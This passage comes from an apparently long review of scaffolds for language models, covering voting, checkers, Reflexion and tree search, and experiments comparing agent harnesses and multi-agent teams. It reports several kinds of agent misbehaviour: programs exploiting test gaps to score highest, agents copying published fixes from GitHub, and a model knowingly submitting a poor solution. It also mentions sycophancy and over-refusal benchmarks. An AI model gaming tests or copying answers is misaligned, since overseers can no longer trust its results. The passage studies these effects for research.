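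AI safety researchers use the term factored cognition for the idea that many small, mostly separate pieces of thinking can together solve a large problem. MAKER is a narrow example, because people had already divided the problem into moves. Meyerson and colleagues also tried a preliminary version in which models split a task in two, repeated this for each half, and voted on the splits and on the combined answers. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. It is still unknown whether important problems can generally be divided this way, and whether a model can find the divisions at a reasonable cost.

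Voting can fail even on puzzles with known strategies. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied it to Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces change places on a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini made most of its errors on a few hard moves, often because it lost count of a long row of identical pieces. From n = 12 onwards, it got these moves wrong more than half the time. The n = 12 puzzle has only 168 moves, but step-by-step voting solved it in just 16 per cent of runs.

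One alternative to voting alone has the model predict eight moves ahead when votes on the next move disagree, and combines predictions that started from neighbouring positions. The model may get a move wrong when it comes first but right when it is part of a longer sequence. This method raised the success rate to 56 per cent and used about 4.4 times as many tokens as voting.

An error does not always ruin an agent's task. *MASIF* (2026) classified local errors from runs by teams of agents and found that the agent responsible corrected 20.3 per cent of them at once or on its next turn. The formula pˢ therefore underestimates the chance of success on tasks where agents can correct their errors. But an agent needs some sign that it has made an error before it can correct it.

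### Choosing with an imperfect checker

Suppose a model solves a problem in 30 per cent of attempts. Five independent attempts all fail with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168, so they contain at least one right answer 83 per cent of the time. This helps only if the scaffold can identify the right answer. For formal mathematics, it can use a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs. Most checkers are less reliable. Unit tests, for example, can miss a fault in a program, and a model acting as a judge can make mistakes.

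Let α be the share of right answers that the checker accepts and β the share of wrong ones. Bayes' rule, which *Argus* (2026) applies to an agent with a built-in reviewer, gives the probability that an accepted answer is right:

P(right | accepted) = αp / (αp + β(1 − p))

With p = 0.3, α = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the share of accepted answers that are right is 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.14) ≈ 0.67. If the scaffold returns the first answer that the checker accepts and stops after five attempts, it returns a right answer 63 per cent of the time, a wrong one 31 per cent, and nothing 6 per cent. With unlimited attempts it would always return an answer, but only 67 per cent of those answers would be right. A better checker helps more, since if β fell to 0.05, 89 per cent of accepted answers would be right.

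*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that this ceiling can keep a weak model from matching a strong one. The researchers sampled many solutions to short programming tasks, used each benchmark's original tests as the checker, and judged the accepted programs by a much larger set of hidden tests. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. For some of these models, even the accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let them match it. The models are old now, but the argument applies to any pair with the same gap.

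### From voting to tree search

Several well-known algorithms combine these ingredients in different ways. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) describes self-consistency as sampling several lines of reasoning from one model and returning the most common final answer. The method relies on agreement between samples instead of a checker. The right answer can win with a probability below one half, as long as it is more likely than each wrong answer. If it has a probability of 30 per cent and seven wrong answers have 10 per cent each, a large enough sample will almost certainly select it. If one wrong answer has 40 per cent, a large enough sample will almost certainly select that one instead. Self-consistency also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, so it is hard to use for essays or whole programs.

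Reflexion tries again with more information. The model makes an attempt, and a test or a judging model evaluates it. The model then writes a short comment on what went wrong, and the scaffold puts the comment into the context of the next attempt. Plain resampling draws every attempt from the same distribution π_θ(y | c), whereas Reflexion draws the second one from π_θ(y | c, r₁), where r₁ is the comment on the first. If attempt i succeeds with probability pᵢ given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of success within n attempts is

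1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a useful comment raises the chance of success from 30 per cent on the first attempt to 50 per cent on the second. At least one of the two attempts then succeeds 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for two independent attempts at 30 per cent each. A mistaken comment could just as easily lower the chance on the second attempt. A success counts in the formula only if the evaluator recognises it, so a poor evaluator limits Reflexion as it limits resampling.

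Tree of Thoughts has the model rate partial solutions so that the scaffold can abandon a bad start early. The scaffold extends the best-rated partial solutions, or goes back to an earlier point if a branch looks hopeless. With three proposals at each of four levels, there are 3⁴ = 81 complete paths. A search that keeps the best two partial solutions at each level examines only 3 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 21 steps. But if the model rates the only correct first step third, the search discards it and cannot find the solution.

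Language Agent Tree Search, or LATS, applies the same idea to agents that act and receive observations. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, and repeats the following cycle:

1. Starting at the root of the tree, follow the most promising branch until it reaches a point that the search has not yet extended.
2. Have the model propose several actions from there, carry them out, and record the observations.
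3. Rate the new states, and continue from a promising one until the attempt ends.
4. Use the final result to update the average score of every state on the path.
5. If the attempt failed, have the model write a comment for later attempts, as in Reflexion.

The first step needs a compromise between branches that have done well and branches that the search has hardly tried. LATS chooses the state i with the highest value of

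Vᵢ + w√(ln N / nᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the state's average score, nᵢ the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to its parent, and w a weight for exploration. Suppose N = 12 and w = 1. A state with an average of 0.8 after ten visits gets 0.8 + 0.50 = 1.30, and one with an average of 0.6 after two visits gets 0.6 + 1.11 = 1.71, so the search tries the second. An agent can only search this way if it can return to an earlier state. It can restore a file before trying another repair, but it can't unsend an email.

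### Where more calls stop helping

All of these methods need a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. If a checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often (α = β), the probability that an accepted answer is right is just p. A model that reviews its own answer without outside evidence may come close to this. The critic's prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) contains the question, the proposed answer and instructions to be sceptical, but no test result or new fact. Self-review can still work where checking is easier than solving. For instance, confirming that a number solves an equation is easy, even if finding the number was hard. But if the model treats a false statement as true when answering, it will probably do the same when reviewing.

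Repeated calls also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If p = 0, then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is 0 for every n. A model with no information about yesterday's sales can't work them out by reasoning for longer, although one database query might be enough. If p is very small, more attempts help in principle but are rarely practical. When p is one in a million, a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 690,000 attempts. Training a model to reason at length can raise p.

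Even when extra calls work, they can take too much compute or time. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the polynomial number of steps in their strongest result would probably be impractical for a large model. Calls whose answers are put to a vote can run at the same time, but in Reflexion each attempt has to wait for the comment on the last one.

Finally, a stronger search can make results worse if the score is flawed. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Suppose that 30 per cent of a model's programs are right and 69 per cent are wrong in ordinary ways. The remaining 1 per cent are wrong but exploit a gap in the tests, and they get the highest score of all. A scaffold that generates n programs and keeps the one with the highest score returns a right program if the sample contains at least one right program and no exploit.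 The probability is

0.99ⁿ − 0.69ⁿ

| Programs generated | Chance that the chosen one is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

The search is at its best with ten programs. With 500, it almost always finds an exploit and picks it.

Stroebl and colleagues measured a milder form of this effect. They gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests a penalty between 0 and 8. When the penalty was above 0, the average reward often peaked at five attempts or fewer and then fell, even though they subtracted nothing for computation. When the penalty was large enough, the best number of attempts for some models was zero.

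This happens because the problems still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard ones. If the model solves a problem in only 5 per cent of attempts, the checker with α = 0.95 and β = 0.2 accepts four wrong answers for every right one. At this point, a scaffold may do better to report failure than to try again.

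## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Theory explains why a scaffold could help a fixed model, but experiments are needed to measure how much it helps in practice. An experimenter runs the same model on the same tasks in at least two scaffolds and computes the difference, S(θ, s₁) − S(θ, s₂). Of several such comparisons made in 2026, some found no detectable difference, while others found gaps as large as 28 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 55 points for a model small enough to run on a laptop.

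### Three scaffolds on general-assistant questions

The 28-point gap comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, by the independent researcher Jason Starace. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace took 139 questions from its two easier levels and ran five models on them in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data.

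The first scaffold is the ReAct loop. The second, planner-actor-rater, gives one model three roles. The planner divides the task into subtasks, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater reviews progress and either asks for a revision or declares the task finished. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt that contains the plan.

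The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's results with its best and worst scaffolds. The first two columns of figures exclude runs interrupted by a software fault.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, interrupted runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
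| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The fault affected only the Claude models. Anthropic's service sometimes responded to a web request with an error code that Anthropic's own software library could not read, and the run failed. This happened mostly in the two planning scaffolds. Excluding the interrupted runs, Opus scored 56 per cent on Level 2 in ReAct and 84 per cent in planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 points. The 14-point figure is correct if every interrupted run would have ended in a wrong answer, and the 28-point figure is correct if those runs would have gone as well as the others. If the fault struck harder questions more often, which is plausible since it came from web requests, the real gap is between the two.

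It is also unclear how much of this gap comes from the planning and rating. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, so a comparison with ReAct measures the combined effect of tools and structure. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, and their estimated advantages over ReAct were almost the same for Opus, so most of the 28-point gap is between scaffolds with different tools. Haiku did much worse in planner-then-executor, where it answered only 22.6 per cent of the Level 1 questions correctly, than in planner-actor-rater, which had the same tools.

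Starace planned to let the models reason at length before answering but switched this off to control costs. A written plan may help more when a model can't reason privately first. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found weak evidence for this with a small Qwen model on 45 coding tasks. Switching its reasoning off lowered its score by 11 points in mini-swe-agent but raised it slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. This is only one model on few tasks, but it suggests the GAIA gaps might have been smaller with reasoning on.

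The smallest gaps in the table may be mostly due to chance. Each gap is the best score minus the worst, which can't be negative, so random variation alone produces a positive gap.

The planning scaffolds did change how the models worked. On Level 2, the models averaged 22.0 tool calls per attempt in ReAct, 8.8 in planner-actor-rater and 6.4 in planner-then-executor. In attempts where a tool call failed, they still reached a right answer 38 per cent of the time in ReAct, 57 per cent in planner-actor-rater and 51 per cent in planner-then-executor. A rater may catch such errors, or a written plan may still be usable after a failed step, but the experiment tested neither explanation. Starace had also predicted that planning first would help with questions that come with documents to read. It didn't, although only 16 questions had them.

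### Coding products against general-purpose loops

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI tune their coding agents to their own models, so one might expect these agents to do better than a general-purpose loop. METR tested this in February 2026. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person needs for it, that an agent completes about half the time. METR normally uses either ReAct or its own scaffold, Triframe, which works as follows:

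1. An advisor call suggests a strategy.
2. Several actor calls, made in parallel, each propose a next action.
3. Several rater calls, also in parallel, compare the proposals.
4. The scaffold carries out the action with the highest rating and returns to the first step.

In the discount function repair, for example, one actor might propose changing the faulty line immediately, and another might propose running the tests first. The raters would choose between these proposals before any change to the file. Triframe makes several calls for each action and, unlike a tree search, does not go back to try the actions it rejected.

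METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. It estimated the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, so Triframe was probably somewhat better for GPT-5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

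These percentages measure how often one scaffold came out ahead, not by how much. A figure near 50 per cent can mean that two scaffolds are equally good or that the test was too noisy to tell them apart. METR concludes only that the difference is probably not huge. The comparison was also demanding for the commercial products, because each was compared with whichever of METR's scaffolds seemed to suit its model better. Preliminary measurements suggested that this was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5.

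Claude Code and Codex are built mainly for work with a person present, but METR's tasks run without one. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. In one Claude Code run, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes to the prompts could moderately improve both products. A shortage of tokens is a less likely explanation for their results, because the time horizon barely changed when METR raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens.

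Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, made a similar comparison on 80 private coding tasks, which are unlikely to be in the models' training data. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 per cent of them in Anthropic's own agent software and 50.0 per cent in deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from many companies. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 per cent in OpenAI's Codex and 54.4 per cent in deepagents. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but the 95 per cent interval for the Opus difference runs from 10 points in favour of deepagents to 7.5 in favour of Anthropic's software, so the test does not rule out a sizeable effect.

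The average for Opus may combine two opposite effects that cancel out. Anthropic's software was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks from real code repositories and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 tasks from programming contests. A difference this large between the two kinds of task would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). But Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the results, and there were few contest tasks, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5 solved every contest task in both scaffolds and did not show the pattern.

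Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever the agent had written by then. Opus reached this limit in 32 of 160 runs with deepagents but in only one run with Anthropic's software. Eleven of those 32 runs had already produced a correct repair. Counting every stopped run as a failure would have put deepagents at about 43 per cent, behind Anthropic's software instead of slightly ahead, although chance could still explain a gap of that size.

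### Similar scores at different costs

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, reports the largest differences in cost. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once per task.

| Scaffold | Solved, Qwen | Solved, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
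| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while the largest difference in the share of tasks solved was 8 percentage points. The number of turns was similar, so the difference in token use comes from the tokens recorded for each turn.

Some of the difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Qwen in Goose solved 48 per cent of the tasks and took about 18 turns per task, so its 28,142 tokens per solved task is only about 750 per turn. That is very low for a scaffold that sends its instructions and the whole history with every call. According to Liu and Han, even mini-swe-agent's instructions and tool description take up about 800 tokens. Goose reports a single total with no breakdown, whereas the totals from the other two scaffolds include input, output and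 cached tokens. If Goose leaves out repeated or cached input, the real difference is much smaller than 40-fold.

Such errors are easy to make, and an earlier version of Arjmandi's study contained one. Some model providers include cached tokens in their count of input tokens, and others list them separately. Arjmandi's software assumed that all of them list cached tokens separately, so it recorded 1,950 input tokens for a run that had 1,000, of which 900 came from the cache and 50 were newly stored there. The earlier version therefore reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's software and 1.8 times as much as Codex. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Anthropic's software and 1.2 for Codex. The corrected figure for Opus is still uncertain because 58 runs left no record of their usage.

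In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on 642 software tasks whose instructions and tests they had checked and repaired. They used three models with public weights and three scaffolds: mini-swe-agent, which has a single shell tool, and Pi and OpenCode, which have separate tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
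| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Only Inkling's score changed much with the scaffold. Dan and colleagues calculate that the scaffold explains 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether attempts succeeded, compared with 2.7 per cent for the model and 32 per cent for the task. The scaffold's share would probably be higher on a harder set, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved nearly everything, which left little room for their scores to change between scaffolds. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, and Kimi K3 solved 41 in Pi and 45 in OpenCode.

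Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in each of the three scaffolds. Liu and Han also found that cost depends on the combination of model and scaffold. On their hardest tasks, the most expensive of three scaffolds cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8 per cent more with Claude Opus 5.5.

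Liu and Han trace these differences to the text a scaffold sends with every call, the history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, about 20 times as many as mini-swe-agent's. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-swe-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and every step sent a longer history.

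### How much changes when nothing changes

Models sample their tokens at random, so an agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Most comparisons ran each model and scaffold pair only once, so their results can't separate the scaffold's effect from this variation. Liu and Han measured the variation by running the same model in the same scaffold again. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on 445 other tasks.

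On the 45 hard tasks, repeating a run with nothing changed altered the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks. Changing the scaffold also altered 13 per cent, while changing the model altered 26 per cent. The agents edited much the same files after a change of scaffold as after a repeated run. Each scaffold scored highest with some models, and none was ahead on average.

These figures make it possible to estimate how large a difference chance can produce. Suppose that two runs of equally good agents disagree on a share f of n tasks, and that each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of

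√(f / n)

With f = 0.13, the standard deviation of the difference is 5.4 points for 45 tasks, 5.1 points for 50 tasks and 1.7 points for 445 tasks. If the same f holds for Vats and Golev's 50 tasks, their largest difference, 8 points, is only about one and a half standard deviations from zero.

A set of 45 tasks is too small to reliably detect even fairly large effects. Two runs disagree on about six of the tasks. If the same scaffold does better on all six, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 per cent, just within the usual 5 per cent threshold. If it does better on only five of the six, the probability is 22 per cent. According to Liu and Han, 45 tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time, while 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

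A single run of even a large test can give a misleading result. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. When Liu and Han repeated the test, mini-swe-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

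Liu and Han did find some real effects. On the 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely reason is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, does not ask the model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. Raising the limit and rerunning the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but is not statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-swe-agent over two runs.

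### Why the results differ

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Tasks | Attempts per task | Gap between best and worst scaffold, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* | 5 models, 3 scaffolds | 139 | 3 | 3 to 28 |
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | 2 models, 3 scaffolds | 50 | 1 | 2 and 8 |
| Arjmandi | 2 models, 2 scaffolds each | 80 | 2 | 1.25 for both |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 scaffolds | 642 | 1 | 0.9 to 7.5 |
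| Liu and Han, larger set | 4 models, 3 scaffolds | 391 to 445 | 1 or 2 | 1.8 to 9.2 |

The coding studies compared similar scaffolds. Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent all let the model run commands, read the results and decide what to do next, which may be most of what a capable model needs to repair software. Liu and Han tested Claude Code without its shell, without its file-editing tools, and in a version from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5 solved the same number of the 45 hard tasks, give or take one. Starace's scaffolds differed more, both in their tools and in how they organised the work.

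How well an experimenter connects a scaffold to a benchmark can affect the score more than the scaffold's design does. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison of five scaffolds in which one scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. Its developers would call the lower score a setup error, but a reader who didn't know about the setup would think the scaffold was bad.

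The scaffolds being compared also need the same limits and network access. Vats and Golev stopped Goose and OpenHands after 40 turns but could not set such a limit for OpenCode. In Dan and colleagues' test, mini-swe-agent ended any command that ran for more than 30 seconds, while the other two scaffolds had no such limit. In early trials, Liu and Han gave their agents web access, and the agents downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71 per cent of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Otherwise, a scaffold with better web tools could have scored higher by helping the model copy the answer.

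A feature of a scaffold also helps only on tasks that need it. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One sent the model the full history, and the other shortened old tool results as the context filled and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt, the second version raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72. Current models usually have far larger windows, and Dan and colleagues gave theirs a million tokens. In Liu and Han's tests, Qwen3.8-27B overflowed its window in 11 of 45 attempts in mini-swe-agent, which doesn't shorten the history. But most of those attempts were on tasks it also failed in the two scaffolds that do shorten the history.

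### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Contrary to Starace's prediction, the strongest models did not consistently have the smallest gaps between scaffolds. A stronger model might be expected to gain less from software that plans, catches errors and judges when the work is finished, since it can do these things itself. Among the Claude models, the gap did shrink with strength on the easier questions, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but on the harder questions it was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus.

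A scaffold may help most on tasks at the edge of what a model can do. Opus answered most of the Level 1 questions correctly in any scaffold, so a better one could add little. It may have been able to answer many Level 2 questions only with suitable tools and structure. If so, a better model needs less help with any given task but may gain as much from a scaffold on harder tasks as a weaker model does on easier ones. The GAIA results fit this explanation, but the differences in tools or the interrupted runs could also have caused them.

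The coding evidence leans the other way. Ramp, a financial software company, ran 13 models both in a generic scaffold with only a shell and in the scaffolds made by the models' developers. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reproduces part of the data and compares it with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks.

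| Model | Index | Own scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

The post lists only these six models, which had the largest and smallest losses. Across all 13, models with higher index scores tended to lose less in the generic scaffold, but the trend was weak (p = 0.051, with the index accounting for about 30 per cent of the variation in losses). GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, but Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder 0.8. The losses may depend on the company as well as the model's strength, since models from one company share a scaffold and developers may train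 a model to work in it.

Other coding results fit the trend. Inkling was the weakest of Dan and colleagues' three models and the only one with a large gap between scaffolds. On Liu and Han's 445 tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 4.7 and 9.2 points for the two Qwen models, and about 2 points for the higher-scoring DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 solved more than 93 per cent of these tasks in every scaffold, so its gap could not have been large. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) varied the parts of a single scaffold instead. As Liu and Han summarise it, capable models did as well with only a shell as with a larger set of tools, and at lower cost.

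The largest effects appear in models small enough to run on a laptop. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested their scaffold of the same name against three others, using four open models with 2 to 35 billion weights and 18 tasks. Mingbird averaged 0.886 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. The smallest model scored 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of the other scaffolds. In the other scaffolds, it usually failed because it stopped before finishing the work, not because it made a mistake. Mingbird runs checks on the files and doesn't let the model finish until they pass.

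Wang and Huang designed the tasks as well as the winning scaffold, Mingbird. The rival scaffolds were built for larger models and different operating systems. The size of Mingbird's advantage is therefore unreliable, but a separate test suggests that its end-of-task checks help. On 18 new tasks, switching off five of the six checks lowered the average score by 0.152.

Jain (2026), in *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, found a similar contrast between a strong model, GPT-6 Sol, and a cheap one, GPT-6 Luna. Each built the same web service in Codex ten times with only a written brief, and ten times with added specifications, examples and tests that it could run while working. Sol passed the final evaluation in all ten runs either way, and the additions raised its average cost from $0.41 to $2.68. Luna passed in three runs without the additions and in all ten with them, at $0.27 per run. Luna with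 the additions therefore passed as often as Sol without them, at two-thirds of the cost. The experiment used a single task that Sol could already do every time, so it could not show whether the additions would help Sol with something harder. Besides letting Luna test its work as it went, the additions gave it more information about what to build.

All of these experiments keep some kind of scaffold. Even Ramp's generic scaffold is a loop that runs commands and returns the results, and Claude Opus 5.5, like any other model, needs it to edit a file. For coding, the evidence suggests that the choice between reasonable scaffolds matters less as models improve, at least on tasks they already mostly solve, but not that a model could soon work without one.

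### Scaffolds and safety scores

Changing the scaffold can also change how safe a model appears. Developers usually run safety benchmarks on a model directly, but many people use it inside an agent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds: ReAct, a multi-agent arrangement, and map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls (workers), and combines the replies in a final call. Gringras pre-registered the study, which scored 60,112 answers.

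ReAct and the multi-agent arrangement each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided beforehand to treat scores within 2 points of each other as equivalent, and both results met this standard. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one additional unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Much of this drop may come from the form of the questions. Many were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split a question. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained marked options, but at most five of the inputs to any one worker did. The workers therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to use their replies to choose among options the workers had never received.

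In a separate experiment without such a scaffold, Gringras gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Removing the options raised the score by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and by 19.6 on sycophancy, and lowered it by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. The scoring method also changed, because a program can read off a chosen option but another model has to judge an open answer. The score differences therefore reflect the whole test procedure and don't show that the models became safer or less safe.

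The same scaffold can also have opposite effects on different models, which the averages don't show. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8 points. A developer could not have predicted either result from the average or from the other model, so Gringras recommends testing each combination of model and scaffold separately.

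Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the six tested models, to build most of the testing software, which could have favoured that model in ways that are hard to detect. The drop under map-reduce remained when Gringras excluded Opus from the analysis. The benchmarks consist of questions and answers, so they don't test whether a scaffold makes a model more likely to take harmful actions with real tools.

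## Several agents working together: experiments and case reports

Most multi-agent arrangements run one model several times with different contexts. Agent i, with context cᵢ, draws its outputs from π_θ(y | cᵢ), so the agents share the weights θ and differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have read. Some systems use more than one model. Most systems use one or more of five basic arrangements.

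| Arrangement | Flow of work | What it could add | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled answers | task → several agents that never communicate → a program or model combines their answers → result | several attempts at the same time | every agent repeats the groundwork |
| Lead agent with sub-agents | task → lead agent → sub-agents → reports → lead agent → result | parallel work, and a shorter context for the lead agent | details that the reports leave out |
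| Maker and checker | task → maker → draft → checker → objections → maker, until the checker accepts → result | a review from a context without the maker's reasoning | extra rounds, and some mistakes that the checker approves |
| Debate | task → every agent answers → every agent reads and criticises the other answers → vote or judge → result | a chance for one agent to catch another's error | many messages, and agents that copy a wrong answer |
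| Shared workspace | agents ⇄ one set of files, where each agent picks a task, does it and saves the result | work on projects too large for one context | conflicting changes, and faults that spread through the files |

The planner-actor-rater scaffold from the GAIA experiment, for example, is a maker and checker with a planner in front.

Teams nearly always use more tokens than one agent, so a team's advantage can have two sources. Let S(team, B) and S(one, B) be the scores with a budget of B tokens. If the team used B₂ tokens and the single agent used B₁, then

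S(team, B₂) − S(one, B₁) = [S(team, B₂) − S(one, B₂)] + [S(one, B₂) − S(one, B₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the arrangement, and the second is what one agent would have gained from the larger budget. Only an experiment with equal budgets can separate them.

### Six kinds of work, five arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team: agents whose answers are pooled, agents with a lead agent, agents that debate, and a hybrid in which sub-agents report to a lead agent and also message each other. All five arrangements had the same tools and prompts, and each team as a whole had the same iteration limit as the single agent.

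The last two columns of the table give the relative change from the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Pooled answers | Lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Workbench | office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
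| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

On Finance Agent, adding a lead agent raised the score from a single agent's 34.9 per cent to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 81 per cent. Debate between agents did nearly as well there, with a gain of 74.5 per cent. Debate was the best arrangement on BrowseComp-Plus and Workbench, where it raised scores by 9.2 and 5.6 per cent, but it lowered them by 5.4 per cent on software repair and 41.5 per cent on PlanCraft. Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than one agent.

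Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the work divides into separate parts. In a financial analysis, one sub-agent could read the news about a merger while another read official filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the diorite and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers reached it by reading the records after they knew the results. The study's score for task complexity did not predict the difference, since it was 0.41 for Finance Agent and 0.42 for PlanCraft.

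The pooled teams were an unusually weak version of that arrangement because their last step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Their poor results are therefore not evidence against majority voting.

The study also proposes a threshold: more agents stop helping once one agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. In the regression behind this rule, the effect of team size is proportional to

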